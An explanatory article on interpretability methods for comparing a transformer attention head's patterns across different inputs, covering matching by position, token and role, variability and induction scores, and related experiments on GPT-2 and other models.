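# How attention heads are compared across different inputs: matching by position, by token and by role

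## Why do two sentences need to be matched before a head can be compared on them?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Heads move information between the words of a text. For each word, a head computes a set of weights that determine how much information to take from the other words. A model has many heads. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use widely for this kind of work, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

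To find out what a head does, researchers usually run the model on many sentences, record the head's attention weights on each, and look for what stays the same. But the weights for each sentence form a table whose rows and columns correspond to that sentence's tokens, and nothing in the model determines which cell of one table matches which cell of another. The researcher has to decide how to match them, and that decision can make the same head look consistent or erratic.

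### From text to an attention pattern

A language model works on tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary (GPT-2's has 50,257). A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one breaks into pieces called subwords. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), for example, the name "Dursley" becomes "D", "urs" and "ley". GPT-2 also includes the space before a word in the token. Hugging Face's documentation page *GPT-2* gives the example of "Hello", which is token 15496 at the start of a text and token 18435 after a space. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues report in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that "Ralph" is one token with a space in front of it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without. So the same name in two sentences may reach the model as different tokens, and even as a different number of them.

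The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which every layer then updates. Each head uses learned matrices to convert each token's vector into three shorter ones, called the query, the key and the value. Very loosely, the query encodes what to look for, the key encodes what a token offers, and the value is the content that the head passes on.

Take the token at place i, the query token, and any token at place j that it can attend to, a key token. The head multiplies the query at i with the key at j (a dot product) and divides by the square root of the vectors' length, in the sense of how many numbers they hold. The result is a score, s(i, j). A function called the softmax then turns the scores into weights:

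α(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

The denominator sums over every token that i can attend to, so the weights are all positive and those from one query token add up to 1. The head mixes the value vectors in these proportions and writes the result back at position i. In later layers, the vector at "Anna" represents more than the name, because earlier heads have written other parts of the sentence into it.

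The full table of weights on one input is the attention pattern, with one row per query token and one column per key token. GPT-style models generate text from left to right, so a causal mask prevents any token from attending to later ones. Vaswani and colleagues set the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. This leaves a triangle of usable cells, 10 for a four-token sentence and 15 for a five-token sentence. The first row is always a single cell with a weight of 1. Because each row must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant to the head, much of the weight often lands on an uninformative token, usually the first, which Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, call an attention sink.

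### How word order enters

The score as described so far doesn't depend on a token's position. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a position vector to each token's vector. They computed the position vectors from sine and cosine waves, and got nearly identical results when they tried learned ones. GPT-2 uses learned position vectors, one for each of 1,024 positions.

Most newer models instead use rotary encoding, which leaves the token vectors unchanged and rotates each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position. The two rotations partly cancel in the dot product, so the score depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens, as *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) explains. According to *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), open models have mostly moved to rotary encoding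 since 2022, with exceptions such as Kimi K3, which has no explicit position encoding.

The type of position encoding, such as learned vectors or rotary, doesn't settle whether a head can follow absolute places or distances. Elhage and colleagues studied small models with a separate learned vector for each absolute place and still found heads that strongly preferred certain relative positions, including one that attends to either the current token or the one before. Their explanation is that if the position vectors are wave-like, moving along by a fixed number of places amounts to a rotation, which the query and key matrices can learn.

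### Two heads, two sentences

In the example sentences "Anna saw Ben." and "Ben saw Anna.", we treat each word and the full stop as one token, ignoring how spaces affect tokenization. We look only at the last row of the attention pattern, where the full stop attends to the three words, and round its weight on itself to zero. Here are two invented heads.

| | "Anna saw Ben." | "Ben saw Anna." |
|---|---|---|
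| Head P | Anna 0.75, saw 0.125, Ben 0.125 | Ben 0.75, saw 0.125, Anna 0.125 |
| Head T | Anna 0.75, saw 0.125, Ben 0.125 | Ben 0.125, saw 0.125, Anna 0.75 |

The arithmetic is the same for both heads. One word gets a score of about 1.79 and the other two get 0. Since exp(1.79) is about 6 and exp(0) is 1, the softmax gives weights of 6/8, 1/8 and 1/8. The high score goes to the first word in head P and to "Anna" in head T.

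Cosine similarity is a common measure of whether a head does the same thing on both sentences. It is calculated by multiplying two lists of weights entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the lengths of the two lists as vectors. For attention weights, it runs from 0, when the lists put their weight in entirely different cells, to 1, when they are proportional.

Start by matching the cells by position, first word with first word and so on. Head P has 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 both times, so its similarity is 1. Head T has 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 against 0.125, 0.125, 0.75, which comes to 0.203 / 0.594, or 0.34. Now match them by token, "Anna" with "Anna" and "Ben" with "Ben". The figures swap, and T scores 1 while P scores 0.34. (The low figure stays above zero only because every word gets at least a little weight. With one favoured word out of three, 0.34 is what complete disagreement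 about the favourite looks like here.)

Both calculations are correct. Matching by position measures whether attention stays in the same place, and matching by token measures whether it stays on the same word. A researcher who reports only one as "the consistency of the head" is making an unstated assumption about what the head is for.

Both kinds of head occur in real models. Barbero and colleagues show heads in Google's Gemma 7B that attend almost purely by position, including one that attends to the previous token and another that attends to the current one. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) say that a head like P acts positionally on an input and a head like T acts symbolically. They tell the two apart by rearranging the input.

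### What one extra word does

"Position" is still ambiguous in this example. Head P might attend mostly to the first token of the sentence or to the token three places before the full stop, and in a four-token sentence these are the same token. A third sentence, "Yesterday Anna saw Ben.", separates them, because its first token is "Yesterday" but the token three places before the full stop is still "Anna". Most of P's weight moves to "Yesterday" if P attends by absolute index (the token's number counted from the start), and stays on "Anna" if it attends by offset (the distance back from the query token, here the full stop).

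The third sentence distinguishes the two versions of P. But head T also attends most to "Anna", so comparing the third sentence with the first cannot distinguish the offset version of P from T. We need the swapped sentence to tell those two apart.

The favoured word's weight also drops from 0.75 to 0.67, although the old scores stay the same, because the extra word adds to the denominator and 6/8 becomes 6/9. Cosine similarity is unaffected by a change that scales all the matched weights equally, but a measure based on raw differences would make it look as if the head had changed.

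A worse problem is that the longer sentence has 15 cells and the shorter one 10, so at least five cells must go unmatched. Under strict matching by absolute index, these are the longer sentence's entire fifth row, which belongs to the full stop. The shorter sentence's full-stop row is then compared with the longer sentence's fourth row, which belongs to "Ben". Matching by offset does better, since it pairs the two full-stop rows on "Anna", "saw" and "Ben" and leaves only "Yesterday" unmatched.

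The similarity can depend heavily on what the researcher does with the leftover cell. Suppose P is the version that goes by absolute index, so that in the long sentence it gives 0.67 to "Yesterday" and 0.11 to each of the other words. Its full-stop row is then compared with the one from "Anna saw Ben.", matching by offset. If the researcher drops the unpaired cell, the similarity is 0.75, which sounds fairly stable. If the researcher keeps it and counts the missing partner as zero, the similarity is 0.21. The head and the matching rule are the same in both calculations, but the first leaves out the cell that received most of the attention.

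### Alignment, defined

The notation that follows is home-made and not a standard of the field. It puts the different ways of matching into one form.

Write α(i, j; x) for the weight that a head gives, on input x, from query token i to key token j. An alignment is a function that sends each cell (i, j) of the pattern on x to a label, where the labels come from a set that all inputs share. Several cells of one pattern may get the same label, and in that case the attention in them is averaged:

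A(λ; x) = the mean of α(i, j; x) over all cells of x with the label λ

To compare a head on two inputs x and y is then to compare A(λ; x) with A(λ; y), label by label, along with a rule for labels that occur in only one of them. The ways of matching differ only in the label. For position matching it is the pair (i, j) or the offset i − j. For token matching it is the pair of tokens. For role matching it is a pair of roles, a role being the function that a token has in the sentence or task, such as subject or object. The cell that runs from the full stop to "Anna" gets these labels in the three sentences:

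| Sentence | Absolute index (i, j) | Offset i − j | Token pair | Role pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna saw Ben." | (4, 1) | 3 | full stop, "Anna" | end mark, subject |
| "Ben saw Anna." | (4, 3) | 1 | full stop, "Anna" | end mark, object |
| "Yesterday Anna saw Ben." | (5, 2) | 3 | full stop, "Anna" | end mark, subject |

In the first two sentences, matching by role gives the same result as matching by position because the subject comes first in both. This is common in English, so it is easy to conclude that a head responds to grammar when it may only be responding to position. In the third sentence the subject comes second, so matching by absolute index no longer gives the same result as matching by role. Matching by offset still does, at least when the offset is counted from the full stop.

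Labels also differ in how much they lump together. With absolute index, every cell in a sentence has its own label, so no cells within a sentence are averaged together. With offset, the label 1 in a four-token sentence covers three cells, (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3). After averaging, a head that attends to the previous token only from the full stop would look like a weak version of one that does so from every position. With token pairs, a sentence that contains "Anna" twice has both occurrences under one label, even if the head attends to only one of them. Coarser labels make it easier to match cells across sentences, but they hide such differences.

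Some work adds up attention weights instead of averaging them. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, did both for GPT-2. They averaged each cell (i, j) across sentences, which is matching by absolute index. They also added up all the attention to or from each part of speech and divided by the total, which is a rough kind of role matching. In the first layers, they found that the share of attention coming from a part of speech mostly reflected how often it occurs, because each of its tokens contributes a row that adds up to about one. Averaging removes this effect, but it also makes a rare label count as much as a frequent one.

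### One head on two inputs, or two heads on one input

The question here is whether one head does the same thing on two inputs. This is easily confused with whether two heads do the same thing on one input, since both comparisons involve overlaying attention patterns and computing a similarity. Two heads applied to the same sentence produce tables with the same rows and columns, so every cell already has a counterpart and no alignment is needed. The "model view" in Vig and Belinkov's visualization tool supports this kind of comparison by showing thumbnails of all the heads' patterns on a single input. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares heads with each other through their learned weights.

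Two heads can match on one sentence and differ on another. On "Anna saw Ben." heads P and T have identical rows, so their similarity is 1, and anyone who had only that sentence would take them for duplicates. On "Ben saw Anna." their similarity is 0.34. Comparing the two heads on more sentences will expose a false match without any decision about how to align the sentences, but checking whether P itself behaved alike across those sentences requires that decision.

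## What does matching by position measure, and when is it valid?

Early studies compared attention patterns across sentences by eye. Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, plotted the patterns of all 96 heads of translation models on ten sentences per language pair, and found that a head typically shows the same pattern on every sentence. They saw diagonals, where each token attends to itself or a neighbour, especially in the first layer. But people comparing patterns by eye don't stick to one matching rule. About two thirds of the heads showed "balustrades", in which a run of neighbouring tokens all attend to a single token. Balustrades look alike across sentences even when the bars are in different columns, in which case the same head would appear variable in a cell-by-cell comparison.

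### Attention variability

Vig and Belinkov turned position matching into a score. They wanted to separate the heads of GPT-2 small that attend by place from those that respond to content, and defined the attention variability of a head as

Variability = Σₓ Σᵢ Σⱼ |α(i, j; x) − ᾱ(i, j)| / (2 · Σₓ Σᵢ Σⱼ α(i, j; x))

Here ᾱ(i, j) is the mean pattern, the average weight in cell (i, j) over all inputs x. The numerator adds up how far every cell is from its mean. The denominator is twice the total attention, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. When each row adds up to 1, the score is the average share of the head's attention that would have to move to turn each pattern into the mean pattern.

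Take heads P and T again, with only the full stop's row and its three words. P has the same row in both sentences, so it equals its own mean and scores 0. For T:

| | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna saw Ben." | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| "Ben saw Anna." | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.4375 | 0.125 | 0.4375 |

Each sentence's attention differs from the mean by 0.3125 + 0 + 0.3125 = 0.625, for a total of 1.25 across the two sentences. T's score is this total divided by twice the total attention of 2, or 1.25 / 4 = 0.3125.

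With two inputs, the score can't exceed 0.5, even for a head that switches completely. Suppose there are k inputs and the head puts all its weight in a different cell on each. The mean weight in each of those cells is 1/k. Each input's weights then differ from the mean by 1 − 1/k in its own cell and by 1/k in each of the k − 1 others, for a total of 2(1 − 1/k). Halving this gives a score of 1 − 1/k. No pattern can score higher, because the mean of a cell is always at least 1/k of any single weight in it. The maximum is therefore 0.5 for two inputs, 0.9 for ten and nearly 1 for thousands.

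The same ceiling applies to each cell, which matters for long sentences. If only one sentence in the corpus has a 60th token, each cell in row 60 equals its own mean and contributes no variability. Vig and Belinkov scored 10,000 Wikipedia sentences but used only the first 10 tokens of each, to have enough data at every position. Their sentences averaged 27.7 tokens, so the score leaves out well over half of a typical one. They reported that the positional patterns seemed to continue through the rest of the sentence.

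They also considered two more familiar measures, variance and a distance between probability distributions. Throughout, they set aside attention to the first token, which leaves many heads with nearly empty cells. Variance squares the differences, and squaring such small numbers would have given content-sensitive heads a very low score. A distance between probability distributions needs rows that add up to 1, and theirs no longer did without the first token.

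The resulting map has 144 scores, with many low ones in the first layers. The lowest, 0.004, belongs to layer 4 head 11 (counting both from 0), which attends to the previous token. Vig and Belinkov concluded that many early heads attend by position rather than content, though they set no threshold for separating the two kinds.

A low variability score doesn't distinguish a head that attends to an absolute position from one that attends to a fixed offset. Variability compares each row with the same row in other inputs, such as row 4 with row 4, and within one row the first token is always the same distance away.

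### High scores and low scores

A high variability score shows that attention moved between positions, but not what it followed. A third head might attend from the full stop to the subject of the sentence, with the same weights as before. It would favour the first word in "Anna saw Ben." and the second in "Quickly Ben left.", so its variability would be 0.3125, the same as T's. But the favoured token changes from "Anna" to "Ben", so this head isn't following a token. Variability compares sentences whose words and word order both differ. Testing whether attention follows a token requires the same tokens in a new order, which is how *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) scores heads.

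Low scores are ambiguous too. A head that gives a third of its weight to each of the three words scores 0 on any pair of sentences, even though it favors no position. One of the layer 0 heads that Vig and Belinkov describe as position-focused is similar, spreading its attention roughly evenly over all the earlier tokens. Its attention is independent of content, which is what they intended the score to detect, but "positional" suggests that it favors particular positions. A head with a weak preference for a particular word also scores low. If T gave "Anna" 0.4 and the other words 0.3 each, it would still attend most to "Anna" in every sentence, but its variability would be only 0.05.

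*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (Li, Tai and colleagues, 2026) ranked the 144 heads of a small language model by the variance of their attention patterns, matched by absolute index. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even attention, the quarter of heads with the lowest variance averaged 0.837, while other heads in the same layers averaged 0.678. The low-variance heads also gave less weight to the most recent 64 tokens (19.0% against 40.7%). Much of what looks stable under position matching is therefore diffuse attention, rather than the sharp diagonals that most people associate with the term "positional head".

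### Averaging by offset

Offsets offer a way around the shortage of data in long sentences. The usual procedure takes the mean of each diagonal of the attention pattern:

o(d) = the mean of α(i, i − d; x) over all inputs x and all query positions i that have a token d places back

The value at d = 1 is the previous-token score. Every row with an earlier token contributes to it, and sentences of different lengths can be combined without trimming.

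The score needs a sensible threshold. In GPT-2 small, average attention is highest at offset 1, the previous token, for 69 of the 144 heads. But layer 3 head 3 gives the previous token about twice as much attention as all other positions combined, while layer 4 head 11 gives it about a hundred times as much. It makes little sense to give both heads the same label without saying how much attention each gives the previous token.

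The previous-token score obscures which tokens the attention comes from, and it can also mislead on ordinary text. The word before an English noun is often "the" or "a", so a head that attends to articles will get a moderate previous-token score even if its attention doesn't depend on position.

Random tokens break that link. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* averages attention patterns over 500 batches of random tokens in a small two-layer attention-only model. It also runs the model with only the position vectors and again with only the token vectors. From position 8, the previous-token head puts essentially all its weight on position 7 when it has only position information, and all of it on the marker that opens the text when it has only token information. With both, it splits the weight mainly between those two places, and positions 6 and 8 get about 0.07 each. A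 plain previous-token score would make this look like a weak previous-token head, although its position information points almost entirely to position 7.

Even a perfect offset score describes only where a head attends. What the head passes on depends on the value vectors, which differ with every input. In *EXBERT*, Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) found an example of this in BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions, so its heads can attend to later words. They took the output of layer 2 head 0 at the word "of" in a test sentence and searched *The Wizard of Oz* for the 50 places where the head's output was most similar. In all 50, the head attended most to the next word. But the matches also tended to be prepositions, like "of", and often had a possessive word such as "her" after them, so the output carried grammatical information. This is only one head and one search word,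 but it shows that a head can attend by position and still pass on information about content.

### Replacing attention with its average

If a head attends by position, replacing its attention patterns with their average should do little harm. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* with a method they called PAPA. For each head, they averaged the attention patterns cell by cell over a set of texts and used that constant table for every input. They then froze the model, trained a small classifier on its internal vectors, and compared the classifier's performance with that of one on the original model.

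The researchers tested BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in two sizes, on six English tasks that included judging sentiment, checking grammar and finding names. When they replaced every attention pattern, performance fell by 8% on average, relative to the original. When they replaced only the half of the heads that a learned mixing weight showed to be least dependent on the input, performance fell little or not at all. The stronger models lost more performance. In RoBERTa, about 90% of the average patterns had a diagonal, with tokens attending mostly to themselves or their neighbours. An overlapping group of about 40% put most of their weight on the special markers at the start and end of a text.

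These results support position matching to a degree. The average pattern of a head is worth something, and considerably more than a generic one. In the smaller RoBERTa, the score for finding names was 0.92 with normal attention and 0.89 with the averages. It fell to 0.77 when every head used the same hand-made table, in which weight declines with distance. (That doesn't show that absolute places matter more than offsets, since the hand-made table also erased the differences between heads.)

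But it is easy to read too much into the 8%, because some of these tasks hardly need attention. On recognizing paraphrases, RoBERTa scored 0.85 normally, 0.82 with constant patterns and 0.80 with all the heads switched off. On judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where word relations matter more, the scores were 0.47, 0.31 and 0.09. Performance also fell much more on predicting masked words, which these models were originally trained to do, than on the six tasks. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models being specialized in predicting masked words and therefore less able to adapt.

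A small loss also doesn't mean that the heads kept their attention in the same places. A head's attention may vary a lot in ways that don't affect performance on a given task. Hassid and colleagues also found that averages from one dataset worked about as well on the other tasks as averages from each task's own data. This shows that the mean is stable, but head T's mean would also be stable in any large collection where "Anna" comes first half the time.

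The end marker normally comes straight after the last word, so its position depends on the length of the text, and averaging by absolute index would have spread the attention it receives over many columns. Hassid and colleagues therefore moved the marker to the last place of every input, after the padding (blank tokens that bring short texts up to a common length). For sentence pairs, they also fixed the separator in the middle. These fixed positions made position matching valid for heads that attend to the markers. With the normal layout, the same heads would have looked less constant.

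*Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (Yamagiwa, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2022) handles unequal lengths differently. Its method searches for the word-to-word matching that makes two attention patterns fit best, then uses the remaining difference to compare the sentences. The method doesn't need fixed positions, but it wouldn't fairly test whether a head is consistent, because the search has already picked the matching that makes the head look most consistent.

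PAPA dealt with models that read in both directions. Li and colleagues have since applied the idea to GPT-style models during training. Halfway through training a 124-million-parameter model, they took the 25% of heads with the lowest variance, froze each at its mean pattern, and continued training the rest of the model. The final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 0.77%. Freezing randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised it by nearly twice as much, so variance does identify heads that can work with a fixed pattern. More than half of the low-variance heads were in the first four of the 12 layers, which agrees with Vig and Belinkov's map of GPT-2.

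When Li and colleagues froze the heads at the end of training instead, the penalty was 8.2%. This suggests that freezing them at the halfway point did little harm mostly because the model adjusted to the frozen heads. In Qwen3-4B, freezing 10% of the heads with no further training lowered accuracy on five tasks by an average of 0.37 percentage points, and freezing more heads lowered it further.

Li and colleagues also stored each frozen pattern as two lists, one with a preference for each absolute position and one with a preference for each offset. Using these lists instead of the full table changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014%, so for these heads, absolute position and offset together capture nearly everything useful in the mean pattern.

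*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) averages attention by pairs of vocabulary entries rather than by position, then looks for heads that depart from those averages. Positional heads were among the heads that stood out, so the steadiest head in a model when attention is averaged by position can still be an outlier when it is averaged by vocabulary pair.

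### Why some heads follow positions

Position matching works for a head when position dominates its scores. To see when that happens, split the score that a query gives to a token into a part that depends on the token's place and a part that depends on its content. The softmax turns sums into products, so that

α(i, j) = p(j) · c(j) / Σₖ p(k) · c(k)

where p comes from position and c from content, for a given query at i. Dropping c and rescaling p to add up to 1 gives the head's positional kernel. In the first layer this is simply the pattern the head would produce if all the tokens were identical. In later layers the split is only approximate, because the token vectors already mix position with content, and one has to estimate the position part by averaging keys over many texts.

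The kernels in GPT-2 small have three main shapes. Some fall off sharply within a few tokens, some decline slowly, and some are almost flat. In layer 0, the kernels of heads 3, 4 and 7 fall off sharply, and those of heads 5 and 11 are nearly flat. Layer 5 contains several induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it. Their kernels are also nearly flat, as expected, because the earlier occurrence can be at any distance.

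Variability depends a good deal on the kernel. Suppose a head's content part doubles the weight of "Ben" relative to the other words. With a flat kernel, the full stop's attention weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 on "Anna saw Ben." and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on "Ben saw Anna.", which gives a variability of 0.125. If the kernel instead weights the first position 60 times as heavily as each of the others, the variability drops to 0.016, although the preference for "Ben" is just as strong. Near-zero variability therefore means that position outweighs content on the inputs tested, but the head may still have a real content preference.

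Models differ in how their heads produce a sharp kernel. GPT-2's learned position vectors lie roughly along a helix, so neighbouring positions have very similar vectors, and a head could not reliably pick out the previous token by its position vector alone. GPT-2's early previous-token heads, such as layer 2 head 2, instead give higher scores to later positions, and the causal mask removes everything after the current token. The current token would then score highest, but these heads also lower the score of any token that matches the query token, so the previous token scores highest.

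Layer 4 head 11 works differently, and more cleanly, by reading what earlier heads have written into the token vectors. Blurring the position information in those vectors over blocks of ten places just before layer 2 destroys the pattern of layer 2 head 2, but the same blurring just before layer 4 has little effect on layer 4 head 11. Stopping heads in earlier layers from attending to the previous token does break layer 4 head 11's pattern. The pattern also falters where the same token occurs twice in a row, so even the most position-bound head in GPT-2 small depends partly on the words.

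Models with rotary encoding can attend by position more directly. Each pair of numbers in a query or key rotates at its own speed, the fastest by one radian per token. Barbero and colleagues show that if a head's keys are all alike and its query is the same vector turned by the right angle, the rotations line up exactly at the previous token and nowhere else nearby. The positional heads they found in Gemma 7B rely mostly on these fast rotations. These heads are exceptions, because the model as a whole relies much more on the slow rotations, which change little from one token to the next and suit matching by content. The model uses the fast rotations mostly in its first and last layers, so the rule of thumb from GPT-2 that positional heads come early doesn't transfer completely.

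In rotary models, we can estimate from the weights alone how much a head could use position. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) separates the attention score into a fixed term and a term that changes with the distance between two tokens, then compares their sizes. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads that behaved more like induction heads tended to have lower values on this measure, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. Offset matching is therefore an unpromising choice for such heads.

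Bento stresses that the number measures how much a head can use position, and that a head with a high value may still not use it on a given input. A value of zero guarantees that distance doesn't affect the score as long as the token vectors stay the same, but those vectors can carry position information from earlier layers, as they do for layer 4 head 11 in GPT-2.

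## What does matching by token identity measure, and where does it fail?

Head T attends to "Anna" wherever the name appears, so the obvious way to compare its attention patterns is to match "Anna" with "Anna". Researchers match tokens in two ways. They can pool the attention that a particular vocabulary entry gives or receives across many texts, which only works if the entry occurs in those texts. Or they can look for repeated tokens within each text, whatever those tokens are, which lets them compare texts that have no words in common.

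### Pooling attention by vocabulary entry

The simplest version of pooling is a ranked list. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built for inspecting heads. For each head, it lists the query tokens that attend most strongly on average and the key tokens that receive the most attention. It also shows the passages where the head's weights are highest. For one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, both lists are mostly places, with some people and sports teams.

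Lists like these are good for a first guess, but they don't show which query token attends to which key token. A head that attends from "France" to "Lyon" and from "Spain" to "Seville" has the same two lists as one that attends from "France" to "Seville" and from "Spain" to "Lyon". The top passages can also be misleading. Luger and colleagues examined a head that helps the model answer multiple-choice questions, and none of its top passages contained such a question, probably because these questions are a small part of the data.

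Adler and colleagues keep token pairs together in a table of the average attention from each vocabulary entry to every other entry. The averages depend heavily on how one counts texts that lack the key token. Suppose a head gives "Seville" 0.4 of its attention in the 1% of texts that contain it, and gives "the" 0.02 in the 90% of texts that contain it. Counting absences as zero gives "Seville" an average of 0.004 and "the" an average of 0.018, so "the" looks more important. Averaging only over the texts that contain each word gives 0.4 and 0.02, so "Seville" looks far more important. Adler and colleagues use both versions, for different purposes.

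The full table for GPT-2 would have about 2.5 billion pairs per head, and most would never appear in a corpus of manageable size. Adler and colleagues therefore tracked the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which cover about two thirds of the text, and put the rest in a single category. Most names and rare nouns, for which token matching is most appealing, fall into that category.

They also tested how much of a model's behavior the table captures. They replaced each head's output in GPT-2 small with the output the table predicts from the tokens present, ignoring their order. On ordinary text, the prediction loss rose by 2.36 nats. For scale, guessing evenly among all of GPT-2's tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. On prompts where the model could predict the next token from a repeated sequence, the loss rose by 9.19 nats. The replacement also averages the content that each token passes on,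 so attention doesn't account for the whole increase, but a table of token pairs clearly misses something important about repetition.

### Looking for repeats within one text

Take a text that consists of a start marker followed by "lamp fox seven lamp fox seven". When the model reaches the second "lamp", two earlier tokens are of interest. The first "lamp" is the duplicate, and the first "fox" is the token that came next last time. The duplicate-token score is the average attention that tokens give to their own earlier copies. The induction score is the average attention that they give to whatever followed those copies. Here are both for an invented head, which puts the rest of its attention elsewhere:

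| Query token | Earlier copy | Weight | Token after the earlier copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second "lamp" | first "lamp" | 0.05 | first "fox" | 0.80 |
| second "fox" | first "fox" | 0.05 | first "seven" | 0.70 |
| second "seven" | first "seven" | 0.10 | second "lamp" | 0.60 |
| Average | | 0.07 | | 0.70 |

This head has an induction score of 0.70 and a duplicate-token score of 0.07. Neither calculation depends on what the words are. The label of a cell is now a relation, "the key token follows an earlier copy of the query token", instead of a pair of words such as "lamp, fox". Any text with a repeated token has cells with that label, so the scores can be compared between texts that share no words. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) computes the induction score for a model that handles both text and speech, using random text tokens, random speech tokens and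 a mixture of the two.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe the standard measure, the prefix matching score, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeat the sequence four times and put a start marker in front. The score is the average share of attention that goes to the tokens induction would predict. An induction head must also pass a copying test, which checks that the head makes the token it attends to more likely as the next output.

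As with the previous-token score, random tokens keep a head from scoring well for reasons such as attending to "fox" because foxes are plausible at that point, but they don't entirely rule out attention based on position. In the toy example, every induction target is two places before the query token, so a head that always attended two places back would score 1. With a repeated sequence of 25 tokens, the targets are 24, 49 and 74 places back, and a head is unlikely to attend at exactly those distances because of position alone. Varying the length of the repeated sequence would rule out this possibility.

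An induction head depends on other heads, because the first "fox" doesn't by itself contain information about "lamp". In the basic mechanism, a previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the one after it. The vector at "fox" then includes something like "comes after lamp", which the induction head can match with the current token "lamp". Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends to the first "lamp" and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the next position. The score doesn't show which mechanism a head uses.

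The pooled table predicts duplicate-token heads better than induction heads. A duplicate-token head attends to copies of the current token, so its weight falls on the table's diagonal, where each vocabulary entry is paired with itself. In GPT-2 small, layer 0 head 5 has the highest duplicate-token score on repeated random tokens, 0.72, and Adler and colleagues found that its output was among the easiest to predict from the table. An induction head at "lamp" attends to the token that followed "lamp" last time, which could be anything, so the table can't predict it in this way.

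Researchers also have to decide how high a head must score to count as an induction head. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) requires a head to exceed the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and copying. The study used this threshold to check that the heads it associated with a user's opinion were not just induction heads. The threshold works as a relative standard, but about 5% of heads will pass each test in any model, even one where all the scores are low.

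### From random tokens to ordinary text

A high score on repeated random tokens shows that a head can perform induction, but not how much it does so on ordinary text. Adler and colleagues measured how far each head's output in GPT-2 small departs from the pooled table's prediction. On ordinary text, the induction heads were in the bottom third, because natural text rarely contains the repetition they respond to. When the text repeated itself, four of them (layer 5 head 1, layer 6 head 9, and layer 7 heads 2 and 10) showed the largest increases of any heads, between 0.48 and 0.64 on a measure based on cosine similarity.

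*Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by a researcher who had worked at Redwood Research, argues that repeated random tokens remove every meaningful connection between words, leaving induction as nearly the only useful strategy. Heads that do complicated things on real text may therefore fall back on induction in this test. The essay points to four GPT-2 heads that are all in the top 10% on both prefix matching and copying, even though they play two different roles in a task about identifying names. In a comment under the essay, the author adds that some heads in GPT-2 small depend heavily on distant context but score low on induction. So the induction score can group together heads that use context differently, and it can miss other heads that use context.

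*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* gives an idea of how large the gap is. The study ran a small two-layer model with two induction heads on ordinary web text, and fed those heads information from an unrelated text except along the paths that matter under a proposed explanation. An explanation scores 100% if the loss on every token stays the same, and 0% if it does no better than cutting both heads off from the real text.

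The textbook explanation, with one matching token and one previous-token head, scored 28.2%. Letting the induction heads also read what other first-layer heads had written about the same tokens raised this to 48.6%, and letting the match extend over three tokens raised it to 55.2%. Much of the remainder came from what the study calls parroting, in which one of the two heads also attended to certain words because they tend to recur, whether or not the preceding token matched. Adding the paths needed for parroting raised the score to 73.5%. The pooled table would pick up this preference for particular words, so describing this head requires both forms of token matching.

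Other evidence is more favorable to the textbook explanation. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports replacing an induction head's attention with a simple rule that attends to exact one-token matches and the first token. The rule recovered about 65% of the loss difference caused by removing the head, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from path patching, which uses the absolute error on every token, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

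Luger and colleagues instead compute the induction score on ordinary text. This measures behavior that occurs in the data, but it brings back the problems that random tokens were meant to solve. Words that follow an earlier match may be plausible for other reasons, and may also be close by.

### Separating identity from nearness

Many heads attend mostly to nearby tokens. Common words recur quickly, so their earlier copies tend to be nearby too, and a head's average attention to matching tokens will be high even if token identity doesn't affect where it attends.

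Suppose a head gives 0.05 of its attention to each of the last ten tokens and 0.005 to each of the hundred before that. If "the" last occurred eight places back and "lantern" sixty places back, the earlier "the" gets 0.05 and the earlier "lantern" gets 0.005. A raw token average would make the head appear to match "the" with "the" ten times as strongly as "lantern" with "lantern", even though its attention depends only on distance.

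Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, corrects for this by dividing the attention on a matching token by the head's average attention at the same distance. The result, called the lift, is 1 when the head shows no preference for the match. In the example, both words have a lift of 1. If another head had the same averages at each distance but gave the earlier "lantern" an attention of 0.02, its lift would be 4, even though each of the ten nearest tokens gets more attention.

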